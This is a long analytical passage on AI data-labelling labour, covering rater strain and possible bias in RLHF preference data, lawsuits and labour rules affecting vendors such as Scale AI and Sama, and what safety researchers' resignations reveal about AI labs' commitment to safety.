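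Wang and colleagues argue that human specialists remain valuable. GPT-4 scored 86 per cent on a test of judging answers, well behind models trained on good human data, and it tended to rate answers in its own style more highly. This argument has weakened because GPT-4's successors are far better. Leading labs were still hiring specialists in 2025, which is stronger evidence because those labs had the best AI judges available.

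Forecasts for the whole market show growth but differ widely. Tubaro (2025), in *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence*, cites an estimate of $17.1 billion a year by 2030, up from $3.8 billion in 2024. Silva cites one of $10.2 billion by 2034. Neither forecast includes an estimate of how much of the money would reach workers. In the American survey, 36 per cent of respondents believed they were training AI to replace them in their own jobs.

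### Whether poor conditions make models worse

American workers surveyed by AWU-CWA and TechEquity think bad working conditions also make the data worse. If they are right, labs have a selfish reason to improve those conditions. More than half of the workers with a target time for each task said it was often too short to do the work accurately, and 87 per cent said they were regularly given tasks without enough training. These are plausible causes of mistakes, but the survey did not measure mistakes.

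Tubaro and colleagues found managers in Madagascar who credited stable teams and supervision with better quality. On one platform, complaints about quality led to Venezuelans being limited to 10 per cent of the tasks in international projects. The researchers attribute the quality problems mainly to power cuts, slow internet and old computers. The limit fixed none of these and made workers compete harder for the remaining tasks. Nobody compared the models trained on the resulting data.

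Distress may also change what raters prefer. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose an audit to test this. They suspect that raters under prolonged strain favour answers that offer immediate sympathy and unconditional validation over answers that turn sooner to practical help. A model trained on these raters' choices might then comfort a user in crisis for too long before suggesting where to get help.

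Suppose that raters who are not under strain choose the comforting answer 50 per cent of the time, that strained raters choose it 65 per cent of the time, and that strained raters supply a fifth of the judgements. The comforting answer's overall share is then

0.50 + 0.2 × (0.65 − 0.50) = 0.53

A reward model that learns this share exactly will score the comforting answer about 0.12 higher than the other. Collecting more judgements under the same conditions would not help, because errors cancel only if they go in different directions.

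Reinforcement learning can then amplify the effect. In theory, it multiplies the odds of the comforting answer by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. The odds rise by 13 per cent if λ is 1 and more than triple if it is 0.1. All these numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real values.

Ordinary quality control might miss such a bias. Wang and colleagues kept the three judgements on each comparison that agreed best and discarded comparisons where even those differed widely. This removes careless raters, but if most raters are under the same strain, they will agree with one another. The high agreement among the remaining judgements is also partly a product of the filter. Shared conditions also make the bias harder to measure. If judgements within groups of 200 people correlate at 0.1, 1,000 raters provide only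 as much information as 48 independent ones.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk admit that the evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and that direct evidence from preference ranking "remains limited". Their idea holds only if moderators also rank answers or the ranking itself includes enough distressing prompts. Public sources do not show how often the same people moderate and rank. In the African survey, 18 of the 78 moderators also labelled data, though labelling data is different from ranking answers.

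The most direct test would be to check whether raters prefer validating answers more as they see more disturbing material. This requires records of who judged what and when, which the labs and vendors hold. Outsiders can test only the finished models. If exposure has this effect, those models should be unusually comforting towards people in distress but not when answering neutral questions. But a company might have trained its model to behave that way on purpose, so this pattern would not prove that the raters' working conditions caused it.

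## Lawsuits and labour rules on data work

Data workers in the United States and Kenya have sued over many of the conditions the surveys describe. The courts have to decide whether a rater is an employee or an independent contractor, who is liable when the work makes someone ill, and whether workers can sue a foreign client in the country where they did the work.

Scale AI has agreed to pay $12.5 million in one case without admitting liability, and Kenyan courts have ruled that they can hear claims against Meta. Neither outcome is a finding that either company mistreated its workers.

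| Case | Main claim | Status |
|---|---|---|
| McKinney v. Scale AI, California, December 2024 | Scale wrongly treated workers as contractors and underpaid them | Settlement with preliminary court approval |
| Schuster v. Scale AI, US federal court, January 2025 | Distressing material caused psychological injury | Allegation |
| Suit against Surge AI, California, May 2025 | Surge wrongly treated workers as contractors | Allegation |
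| Suits against Mercor, US federal court, April 2026 | Mercor failed to protect workers' personal data | Allegations |
| US Labor Department inquiry into Scale AI | Possible breaches of federal pay law | Closed in May 2025 without a public finding |
| Motaung v. Meta and Sama, Kenya, May 2022 | Exploitation, psychological harm and dismissal for organising | Courts ruled that the case could proceed |
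| 185 moderators v. Meta, Sama and Majorel, Kenya, March 2023 | Unlawful dismissal and blacklisting | Courts ruled that the case could proceed |

### Employee or contractor

California law presumes that a worker is an employee, who is entitled to the minimum wage, overtime, breaks and repayment of expenses. Under what lawyers call the ABC test, a company that wants to treat the worker as a contractor has to prove all of the following:

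- A: the worker is free from the company's control.
- B: the work is outside the company's usual business.
- C: the worker runs an independent business of the same kind.

Scale AI would find condition B especially hard to meet because it sells labelled data, which makes labelling part of its usual work. Letting workers choose their own hours helps Scale only with condition A.

Steve McKinney, a former worker on Scale's Outlier platform, sued the company and the staffing firm HireArt in December 2024. According to Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025), he alleged that Scale advertised $25 to $40 an hour, then cut or refused payment when a task ran over its time limit. At $30 an hour, a task with a 30-minute limit would pay $15. Someone who took 90 minutes and was not paid for the extra hour would earn $10 an hour, well below California's minimum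 wage.

McKinney also alleged that Scale took periodic screenshots of workers' computers and moved people to worse-paid projects without notice (King & Siegel, *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million*). Such close monitoring would be evidence of control. Scale disputed the claims but settled before trial. The settlement covers people who did this work while living in California between 10 December 2020 and 28 February 2026.

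The law firm King & Siegel argues that Scale settled because the ABC test is so hard for companies like it to pass. That is plausible, but the firm represents workers in such cases and was advertising for clients. A company may also settle to avoid the cost of a trial. The settlement amount is hard to judge without knowing how many people will share it. If 10,000 people claimed equal shares, each would get $1,250 before legal fees.

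In another suit against Scale, a former worker described how employees can lose pay too. She alleged that Scale's software recorded time at the computer but missed meetings and phone calls, and that the company discouraged her from reporting overtime, according to Gazetteer SF. She said she had no meal or rest breaks even as a full-time employee.

In May 2025 the law firm that represents McKinney sued Surge AI, another large vendor, on similar grounds. Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025) reports that the complaint named Meta and OpenAI as clients and accused Surge of gaining a "major windfall in labor costs". Surge could argue that its annotators choose when they work, but like Scale it would still have to meet condition B.

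Clarkson Law Firm's *AI Taskers and Trainers*, written by the lawyers who brought both suits, calls the legal precedent settled. The test is well established in California, but the Scale settlement left open how a court would apply it to AI raters. The page also suggests that people outside California may have claims if a company based there employed them. The settlement gives them nothing, so a Kenyan who did the same tasks for Scale would have to pursue a claim some other way.

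### The federal inquiry into Scale AI

The US Labor Department investigated whether Scale was complying with the Fair Labor Standards Act, the federal law on minimum wages and overtime. It opened the inquiry in 2024 and closed it in May 2025, according to an unnamed person quoted in Reuters' *US Department of Labor closes investigation into Scale AI* (2025). Scale said it was "pleased with the update".

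The closure is weak evidence that Scale had obeyed the law, because the department published no findings and was changing its enforcement policy at the time. The department stopped applying a 2024 rule on who counts as a contractor, according to Morgan Lewis' *US Department of Labor Rolls Back Biden-Era FLSA Practices* (2025). It also barred its investigators from seeking liquidated damages in settlements before a lawsuit. These damages can double a worker's back pay, so barring them made violations cheaper for employers. There is no evidence that either change caused the department to drop the Scale inquiry.

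Federal law is less favourable to workers than California's. It has no presumption of employment, and courts weigh several factors to decide whether a worker depends economically on the company. Scale could therefore satisfy federal law and still lose under California law.

### Monitoring and personal data

The lawsuits against Mercor, a San Francisco company that hires experts to train AI models, are mainly about privacy. HR Dive reports that contractors filed several on 1 April 2026, after an alleged data breach in March. *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data* (Bindley, 2026) reports at least seven suits by late April and lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among the clients Mercor has had.

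The workers allege that the breach exposed recorded job interviews, facial data and screenshots of their computers. They also accuse Mercor of monitoring their devices and sharing background checks with partners, according to The Jerusalem Post. Mercor denies wrongdoing. These suits do not depend on contractor status, but if Mercor watched its contractors' screens, their lawyers could use this as evidence of control in a dispute over that status, as McKinney's lawyers did against Scale.

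The European privacy group noyb made similar complaints about Scale in October 2026. Euronews' *Why should Big Tech see your tasks?* (2026) reports that the complaints concern how Outlier tracks its 900,000 workers. European privacy law protects contractors as well as employees, so noyb does not have to prove that Outlier's workers are employees.

### Liability for psychological injury

In January 2025 six people who had worked on Outlier sued Scale in federal court in California. Their case is about training chatbots, unlike most of the evidence on psychological harm. One plaintiff said she had to find disturbing images and write prompts about them, including one asking how to hurt the woman in a picture. Another said she answered messages from real people who wanted to take their own lives. *Outlier AI Taskers File Class Action Lawsuit* reports that the plaintiffs describe nightmares, depression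 and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). They allege that Scale gave no proper warning when it hired them and ignored requests for a therapist.

Scale has said it warns workers about sensitive material, lets them opt out and offers wellness programmes. Records of workers' requests would help settle the dispute, as with the counselling at Sama.

The plaintiffs are suing Scale for negligence and under California's Unfair Competition Law, according to Workforce Bulletin, a blog by lawyers who advise employers. To prove negligence, they must show that Scale owed them a duty of care, breached it, and injured them as a result. The case was undecided when the blog described it. The lawyers advised employers to tell workers what they will see, let them opt out, and provide medical monitoring.

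Contractor status complicates the claim. In most American states, injured employees can collect workers' compensation from their employer's insurance without proving fault, but they usually cannot sue the employer for negligence. Scale classified the members of the proposed class in the Outlier case as contractors. If a court decided that they were employees, as McKinney argued, Scale might reply that they should have claimed workers' compensation instead of suing. However, California lets employees sue an employer that did not carry this insurance for them, and presumes that the employer was negligent.

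American moderators have also sought damages from the client rather than the vendor. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to moderators, most of them employed by its contractors, who said the work had damaged their mental health. Facebook did not admit wrongdoing.

A vendor's contract can make such claims harder to bring. In *Young et al v. ByteDance Inc. et al* (2023), two people hired by the outsourcing firm Telus International to moderate TikTok videos sued TikTok but not Telus. The judge sent one of them to arbitration, a private process outside the courts, because she had signed an arbitration agreement with Telus. Courthouse News covered the ruling in *TikTok wins bid to force arbitration in class action over workplace harms*. An AI lab might be able to use a similar clause in a rater's contract with a vendor to keep the rater's claim out of open court.

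### The Kenyan cases against Meta

Daniel Motaung, a South African, moderated Facebook posts for Sama in Nairobi until Sama dismissed him in 2019. He said he lost the job for trying to organise his colleagues. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) reports that Sama provided most of Facebook's moderation for Africa at the time. Motaung sued Sama and Facebook's parent company, Meta, in 2022, alleging exploitation and inadequate care for the psychological effects of the work. Meta replied that the court had no power over it because it was a foreign company that neither resided nor traded in Kenya.

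In February 2023 a Kenyan employment judge ruled that Meta was a proper party to the case. The following month, moderators who were losing their jobs as Sama withdrew from the work filed a second suit, which grew to include 185 people. They alleged that the dismissals were unlawful and that Majorel, the firm taking over the contract, had refused to hire former Sama staff. In April another judge ruled that the court could hear their claims against Meta.

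In an interim order in June 2023, that judge described Meta as the moderators' principal employer and Sama as its agent, reasoning that Meta supplied the work and the digital workspace and set the standards. He also ordered proper medical and psychiatric care for the moderators. An interim order protects people until trial, so his view of Meta's role was provisional.

Settlement talks failed that October. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal dismissed Meta's appeals over jurisdiction, which allowed both cases to move towards trial. The moderators still have to prove that Meta or Sama wronged them.

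In December 2024 their lawyers filed medical reports in which a Kenyan psychiatrist diagnosed PTSD in more than 140 of the 185. These diagnoses are stronger evidence of illness than answers to a questionnaire. But the psychiatrist examined the workers for a lawsuit, after they had lost their jobs, so Meta could argue that some of the distress had other causes.

In a separate suit, 30 former moderators are seeking 3.6 billion shillings from Meta and Sama's Kenyan company, according to Muthoni in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*. That is 120 million shillings each, or roughly $930,000. One of the moderators alleges abuse, intimidation and the dismissal of anyone who did not comply.

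*Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) shows that who was accountable was still in dispute in November. Sama's liquidation, which Perrigo reports the company blamed on lawsuits, had just made the question more urgent. If the courts decide that Sama alone was the employer, the moderators may win awards that nobody can pay.

All these people moderated social media, and none of the suits is about OpenAI's text project. The suits matter for AI work because the arrangement was similar: a foreign client set the rules and a Nairobi firm employed the staff. An AI lab can no longer assume that having no office in Kenya will keep it out of a Kenyan court. OpenAI might still have a better defence than Meta. It sent Sama passages and categories but says it set no productivity targets, so a judge might find that it controlled the labellers' daily work less closely.

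OpenAI's former labellers may also be too late to benefit. Kenyan law generally gives workers three years to bring an employment claim, and Sama's work for OpenAI ended in March 2022.

### The petition to Kenya's parliament

In July 2023, four of those labellers petitioned parliament to investigate Sama and other firms doing such work for foreign technology companies. They also asked it to regulate the outsourcing of harmful technology work and to recognise exposure to harmful content as an occupational hazard.

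Parliament could change the law for every data worker in the country, which a lawsuit over one contract could not do. But a petition cannot win damages for its signatories, and its descriptions of working conditions are allegations until somebody investigates them. The labellers' requests were sensible, because only some of their complaints concerned existing law. A firm could obey every pay rule and still give people hours of violent text to read each day.

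### Google's raters at GlobalLogic

GlobalLogic supplied Google with people to rate and rewrite answers from Gemini and other AI products. WIRED reported in September 2025 that more than 200 of them had lost their jobs the previous month, in at least two rounds. Workers said the dismissals followed complaints about pay and job security. Two filed complaints with the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that protects workers' right to organise.

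One rater said GlobalLogic told him he was dismissed because of a "ramp-down" of the project. GlobalLogic declined to comment to WIRED. Google said the raters worked for GlobalLogic or its subcontractors, which were responsible for their employment and working conditions. Google also said it audits suppliers against a code of conduct.

Both explanations could be true, since a firm that needs fewer people can still choose to dismiss those who complain. Comparing the dismissed raters with those who had complained would help show whether GlobalLogic did so. US law protects employees who act together over pay, even without a union, but not independent contractors. Raters on a platform like Outlier would first have to prove that they were employees.

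### Rules for platforms and labs

The European Union's Platform Work Directive addresses contractor status, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. The law must presume an employment relationship when the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls the worker, unless the platform proves otherwise. Each country decides which facts count, so protection may vary. The directive also requires human review of important automated decisions, such as suspending a worker's account, and bars platforms from processing data about workers' emotional state.

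The directive applies to work done in the EU, wherever the platform is based. A rater in France working for an American platform could therefore benefit, but the directive would not have changed the Kenyan contracts, because the labellers worked outside the EU and Sama already treated them as employees. California's ABC test would not have helped them for much the same reasons. Employee status gives a worker legal rights, but how much those rights protect the worker depends on the country's pay and safety laws.

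The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, has worked on rules that could reach further. In June 2025 its member governments, employers and unions agreed to aim for a binding convention on platform work and a non-binding recommendation, and scheduled the final negotiations for June 2026. A convention binds only countries that ratify it, so Kenyan workers could not rely on one unless Kenya ratified it. Even then, a convention on platform work would fit Sama poorly, because its labellers worked in an office under managers.

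The Partnership on AI's sourcing guidelines fit the Kenyan work much better. They advise companies that buy data work to pay at least a local living wage, run a pilot, choose suitable workers, test the instructions and give workers a way to raise problems. OpenAI is a member of the partnership, which published its first recommendations in June 2021, five months before the labelling began.

If OpenAI had written these guidelines into its contracts, it would have had to ask what Sama paid, and a pilot would have given it a realistic number of passages per shift. The effect on wages would have depended on how a living wage was calculated, since Sama says it already paid one by its own calculation. But the guidelines are voluntary, and a worker cannot sue a lab for ignoring them. The labellers asked parliament for a law, which could have set binding limits on exposure for Sama and its clients.

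## What departures and labour disputes can prove about commitment to safety

The labellers who petitioned Kenya's parliament had little hope of improving their working conditions by complaining to Sama or quitting. Researchers at AI labs can achieve more by complaining or quitting, and their departures have become the public's main clue to how much the labs care about safety. A lab committed to safety gives up some speed or money to prevent harm. Outsiders rarely see a company make that choice, so they look for indirect evidence in who leaves and how data workers fare.

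### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people who think an organisation is getting worse can leave ("exit") or try to improve it by speaking up ("voice"). Loyalty makes them slower to leave. Exit alone is only a warning sign, while voice comes with reasons. A researcher who resigns with a public statement uses both. OpenAI's old exit terms forbade criticism, so outsiders could see that employees had left but not their reasons.

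Employees often raise concerns internally before they resign. For *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 software engineers about their ethical concerns at work and interviewed 21 of them. Engineers typically resigned only as a last resort, after a manager had rejected a compromise or threatened to fire them, or after they had lost hope. The respondents were volunteers, and only one interviewee worked for a big technology company at the time, so AI labs may be different. But the pattern fits Jan Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo, who both argued with OpenAI's leaders before they left.

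Some objections are also easier to settle than others. One of Widder's interviewees reported a possible error in safety software for cranes, and the company investigated and found the cause. Another, who worked for a payday lender, saw no point in complaining because "you're actually asking to shut down the business". Jacob Coxon's objection to the race for superintelligence is closer to the payday lending case, because Anthropic could hardly have met it and remained a leading lab. His resignation is therefore poor evidence of how Anthropic responds when a researcher reports a faulty test.

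Outsiders mostly hear about complaints that failed. *No Simple Fix* (Nedzhvetskaya and Tan, 2024) examines 71 incidents in which AI harmed workers and notes that people whose internal complaints fail often turn to the press, the courts or protest. If a lab listens to a researcher and delays a model, the researcher has no reason to resign and the public may never learn of it. A list of resignations therefore makes labs look less responsive than they are.

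### Whether departures show that safety is losing

CNN (2026) described the people leaving labs that February as "loudly ringing the alarm bell" on their way out. The inference that safety is losing to speed and revenue has three premises:

- Safety researchers can see how their company treats safety.
- They would stay if the company treated it well.
- Leaving costs them enough that they would not do it lightly.

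Most people who led or worked on safety teams satisfy the premise about knowledge. The cost of leaving varies more. Mills contrasts Coxon, who left Anthropic before any of his shares vested, with researchers, particularly from Google, who resigned over safety after years of work, presumably with their shares secure. A resignation that costs little is weaker evidence of how strongly the person feels.

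The weakest premise is that researchers would stay at a lab that handled safety well. Coxon largely agreed about the danger with Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic. Stanciuc describes their situation as a trap, in which everyone seems to believe the risk is real and nobody believes they can stop alone. A reasonable person could either leave or stay at a lab in that position. A departure may therefore reflect a judgement about the whole industry more than the lab's own conduct.

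Defenders of the inference can reply that only a small part of the people who are worried leave. Doteveryone's *Tech workers call time on moving fast and breaking things* (2019), a survey report from a British think tank, found that 59 per cent of people working in AI had worked on products they felt might harm society. Of those, only 27 per cent had quit as a result. This is good evidence that departures understate worry inside companies. It doesn't show that the worry is justified, or that the companies neglected it, because respondents decided for themselves what counted as harmful.

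### Turnover and power struggles

A sceptic can explain many departures without assuming that safety concerns caused them. Good researchers often change jobs, some of them work on safety, and some will cite safety because it sounds better than money. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that labs struggle to keep elite researchers even when they offer enormous pay, prestigious titles and vast computing resources.

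Ordinary turnover explains why there are departures at all, but not why OpenAI's safety researchers appear to have left several times as fast as its other staff, or why so many of them criticised the company in public, which can be risky. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026), which used a random sample from lists of notable whistleblowers, found that speaking out harmed their career prospects in 43 to 57 per cent of cases. AI researchers probably risk less because they are in such demand, but somebody who only wanted a better offer would have no reason to take the risk.

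Both explanations can be true of the same person. Axios points out that researchers choose among companies with different cultures and missions. Someone who moves to a lab they consider more careful may also get a raise.

Power struggles are a more serious alternative explanation for the departures of senior people such as Anthropic's founders, whose motives were mixed. But a bad motive is only a reason to distrust someone's word, and has no bearing on a charge that records confirm. A researcher who quit after losing a fight over a promotion may still be right that the company broke a promise. Evidence of a power struggle therefore most weakens complaints about culture or character, for which outsiders must rely largely on the leaver's judgement.

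### Whether departures reflect well on a lab

A public resignation over safety may be partly to a lab's credit, since a company with no interest in safety would employ few people who might resign over it. Counting resignations could therefore make a lab with a large safety team look worse than one with no team.

However, a company can hire people who care about safety and ignore them. *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance* (Nedzhvetskaya and Tan, 2021) argues that companies employ ethicists partly because experts lend them legitimacy, and that employing ethicists lets companies keep control over how those ethicists use their expertise to criticise. Safety can also help a company recruit, as Fortune (2024) reported after Leike left OpenAI.

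Hiring safety researchers is some evidence of commitment, because even a lab that does it for its reputation has to pay them and risk being embarrassed by them. What the lab lets them do is better evidence. OpenAI's Superalignment team had two prominent leaders and a public promise of computing power, but its researchers still could not get the chips they asked for.

According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic had largely avoided such public rebukes before Coxon's resignation, and most criticism had been aimed at OpenAI. Anthropic may have treated its researchers' concerns better. It also presented itself as the most cautious lab, so people who thought a cautious lab should be at the frontier had nowhere obviously better to go.

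### Who is left to object

Hirschman gave the example of a public school whose teaching gets worse. The parents who care most about quality move their children to private schools first. They would also have complained most precisely about what was wrong, so the school loses its best critics and faces less pressure to improve.

The same could happen at an AI lab. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes how departures from OpenAI dispersed its safety leadership among new and competing organisations. Its examples include Lilian Weng, a former vice president of research and safety, who left in November 2024, and Leike, whose move fits a pattern of safety-focused researchers going to Anthropic. This argument concerns what departures cause, so it could apply even to a careful lab, which might become less careful if it lost its most worried researchers for reasons beyond its control.

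Departures can also encourage those who stay to speak up. In East Germany in 1989, growing emigration led people who wanted to stay to demonstrate for change. Something similar happened on a small scale at Anthropic, where Hubinger and other colleagues spoke publicly within a day of Coxon's resignation. It is unclear whether this gave them any more influence over Anthropic's decisions.

How much a lab loses when someone leaves depends partly on who replaces them. One of Widder's respondents turned down a contract on ethical grounds but regretted it when the company hired someone else, thinking it would have been better to accept the work and do it badly. In another case, a client cancelled a project after a contractor resigned. A large lab with many applicants can probably replace most engineers, but a successor may be less willing to object, and a few specialists are hard to replace.

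Google's staff have shown that people with scarce skills can put pressure on their employer without leaving. In 2018 about 5,000 of them signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to use machine learning in drone targeting, and Google did not renew the contract. The same year, nine influential engineers refused to build a security feature that would have helped Google win sensitive military work. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) cites an argument that a shared culture and the short supply of AI talent have helped such campaigns. Widder and colleagues object that this describes the most privileged part of the AI community, since none of their interviewees who worked on AI felt part of an organised group. The objection is weaker at the leading labs, as the July 2026 staff letter showed.

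Some people stay so that they can warn the public if a lab is about to lose control of a model. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Several promising software engineers have asked me* doubts that this would work. It expects labs to limit the most important information to senior researchers, and to restrict access further as the stakes rise. It adds that an insider gets only one chance to give a warning, which has to be clear. These are good reasons for a junior engineer not to rely on this plan, but they apply less to someone in Hubinger's position.

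### How much one resignation should change the odds

Some invented numbers help to show how weak the evidence from one resignation is. Suppose that every lab is either careless or careful, and that an outsider thinks both equally likely. In a given year, a safety resignation becomes public with probability 0.9 at a careless lab and 0.6 at a careful one. The figure for careful labs is high because they hire people with strong views on safety and cannot satisfy all of them. After a public resignation, the probability that the lab is careless is

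(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.60

The outsider should move only from 50 to 60 per cent, because a resignation was likely either way. If the year passes without one, the probabilities of that silence are 0.1 at a careless lab and 0.4 at a careful one:

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.20

So when people are free to speak, silence is much stronger evidence of care than a resignation is of carelessness.

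Now suppose that exit contracts suppress 80 per cent of these public statements. The probability of a public resignation falls to 0.18 at a careless lab and 0.12 at a careful one, and the probabilities of silence rise to 0.82 and 0.88:

(0.5 × 0.82) / (0.5 × 0.82 + 0.5 × 0.88) = 0.41 / 0.85 = 0.48

Silence now provides almost no evidence. A public resignation still raises the probability to 60 per cent, because the contracts reduced both chances by the same factor.

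This assumes that careless and careful labs use such contracts equally. If only careless labs used them, and the outsider did not know which labs did, silence would raise the probability of carelessness to 67 per cent. Anthropic's agreements were milder than OpenAI's, but both companies used secret non-disparagement terms, so the assumption is at least partly right for these two labs.

Contracts are only one reason people keep quiet. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, found that people who raise ethics issues at technology companies take on great personal risk, especially if they come from marginalised backgrounds. Widder's interviewees also mentioned dependents, medical conditions and work visas. One explained that Indians on American H-1B visas who lose a job often have to find another quickly or leave the country. Releasing staff from non-disparagement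 clauses therefore makes their silence more informative, but still far less so than in the example without contracts.

A public resignation is also weaker evidence of carelessness at a larger lab, because a lab with hundreds of safety researchers will probably have at least one each year however it behaves. If the probability of one in a given year were 0.99 at a careless lab and 0.95 at a careful one, a resignation would raise the chance that the lab is careless only from 50 to 51 per cent.

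It is also easy to count the same evidence several times. If a lab had a public resignation in each of five years, and each resignation were independent evidence, the odds of carelessness would be 1.5 to the fifth power, or about 7.6 to 1, a probability of 88 per cent. But several people may leave over one dispute, or because a colleague persuaded them, so the true figure would be lower.

### Why a specific claim counts for more

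The result changes a great deal if the person leaving makes a charge that outsiders can check. Suppose that half the public resignations at careless labs include a charge that records later confirm, such as a broken promise. At careful labs, which also break promises occasionally, suppose that one in 20 do. The probability of seeing such a resignation is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 at a careless lab and 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 at a careful one. Starting again from even odds, the probability that the lab is careless is now

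0.45 / (0.45 + 0.03) = 0.94

The resignation alone accounts for only the rise from 50 to 60 per cent, and the confirmed charge accounts for the rise from there to 94.

With the same numbers, a resignation without a confirmed charge lowers the probability that the lab is careless to 44 per cent, slightly below where it started, because a careless lab would often have given the person something definite to report. But confidentiality agreements stop many people from giving details, so a vague resignation probably changes the probability by less than this.

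Leike's complaint about OpenAI's culture was weak evidence when he made it. His complaint about computing power became much stronger evidence once other people familiar with the team's work backed it up. Coxon's fear that Anthropic will cut corners is a forecast, so no record can confirm it unless that happens.

Checkable claims are not always the most important ones. Budgets, contracts and advertisements leave records, but few records show how likely a lab is to control superintelligence. Anyone who counted only confirmed charges would learn more about those documented matters than about whether OpenAI's future models will be safe.

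Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence is a partial exception. Anthropic could refute it by producing a convincing plan, and Hubinger was in a position to know whether it had one. His statement is therefore better evidence about Anthropic's preparedness than Coxon's resignation, even though Hubinger did not resign.

### The case that labour conditions are evidence about safety

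Data workers' departures reveal less than researchers' do because firms end many data workers' contracts when a project stops or demand falls. The workers' treatment on the job might reveal more. If safety includes preventing present harms, exploiting data workers is itself a failure of safety. It is less clear whether such exploitation is also evidence of how a lab handles risks to everyone else.

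In *The Exploited Labor Behind Artificial Intelligence*, Williams, Miceli and Gebru (2022) argue that researchers should treat harmful AI systems "as both causes and consequences of unjust labor conditions". In their view, cheap labour lets companies release systems quickly, without adequately studying the harm those systems may do, and workers who cannot afford to lose their jobs find it hard to push back against unethical practices. They argue that harmful systems would spread more slowly if companies had to treat these workers properly.

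Bad conditions can also damage safety work directly. Williams and colleagues give the example of Sama's moderators for Meta, who had to judge violence in a video within 50 seconds, however long or disturbing it was. *TIME* had reported that this policy might be why hate speech and incitement to violence stayed on Facebook in Ethiopia. The example concerns social media, and the link is only a possibility, but pressure on workers could plausibly endanger the public in this way.

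The argument about speed fits the leading labs less well. Sama's labellers cost OpenAI so little that doubling their pay would hardly have delayed ChatGPT. Labs spend far more on preference data, and higher pay for that work might slow them down a little, though they spend much more on computing power.

Poor working conditions might instead be a symptom of a company's priorities. In a later essay for the Social Science Research Council, Williams and Miceli attribute all of AI's present and future harms to deliberate human decisions, and say companies put record profits first. If the same executives put profit ahead of both workers and the public, mistreatment of workers would be a warning that the public is at risk too. But this argument assumes that the same priority governs how executives treat both groups, which is what it needs to prove.

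A more modest version of the same idea is that OpenAI was careless. It never said that it had checked Sama's counselling, and its board learned of Microsoft's early release in India only by chance. Both cases suggest that OpenAI did not watch its partners closely enough, though two lapses involving different people are weak evidence of a habit.

### How labour standards and safety can come apart

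Researchers and data workers have very different bargaining power. In a 2021 chapter, Nedzhvetskaya and Tan examined 25 collective actions involving AI between 2010 and 2020. People who design AI systems mostly protested about how their employers used their work, and ten of the 25 actions were against particular corporate contracts. People who supply data or work under algorithms mostly protested about their own working conditions. The sample comes largely from English-language news, so it probably misses many protests by data workers in poorer countries.

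*No Simple Fix* found that employers were more likely to fix AI harms for workers who had recognised expertise or were hard to replace. Other workers had less success and had to rely more on courts and regulators. The incidents in the paper mostly involved harm from algorithms at work, but the same reasoning applies to pay. A lab has to keep its alignment researchers happy because competitors want them, while a vendor can usually find more raters. How each group is treated may therefore reflect its bargaining power more than the lab's values.

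Self-interest also gives a lab's executives more reason to prevent a catastrophe than to treat labellers well. A loss of control over AI could kill them along with everyone else, but low wages in Nairobi do not put them in danger. Even a selfish company could therefore take catastrophic risk seriously while neglecting its labellers. A lab could also pay raters well and still race to build more powerful AI. Anthropic, for instance, aimed to pay its early raters well and later dropped its promise to pause.

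Even a single lab may treat its data workers inconsistently. The InstructGPT contractors who answered OpenAI's survey generally thought their pay was fair, while the labellers OpenAI hired through Sama were poorly paid. Judging OpenAI by one group would lead to the opposite conclusion from judging it by the other.

Poor conditions are also too common in the industry to distinguish one lab from another. If 80 per cent of careless labs and 70 per cent of careful ones used vendors that treated workers badly, learning that a lab used such a vendor would raise the probability that it was careless from 50 to 53 per cent. These numbers are invented too, but Fairwork's low scores for data work vendors suggest that the problem is widespread.

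Williams and colleagues hope that well-paid staff will use their security to defend data workers. They describe two Amazon designers, Emily Cunningham and Maren Costa, who helped organise a climate campaign that more than 8,700 employees signed. They write that Amazon disciplined the two for this but fired them only after their group invited office staff to hear warehouse workers describe conditions during the pandemic. The National Labor Relations Board found the firings illegal, and Amazon later settled. The timing supports the view that Amazon feared an alliance between office and warehouse staff, though the earlier discipline shows that it also disliked the climate campaign.

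Such alliances seem to be rare at AI labs. None of the four requests in the Right to Warn letter concerned data workers' pay or conditions. Widder and colleagues cite one respondent who worried about underpaid data labellers and 17 who worried about military uses of their work. A lab can therefore satisfy many of its safety-minded staff without changing anything for its raters.

Comparing labs would show whether those that treat raters better also keep more of their safety promises. The leading labs publish too little about their raters for outsiders to make the comparison.
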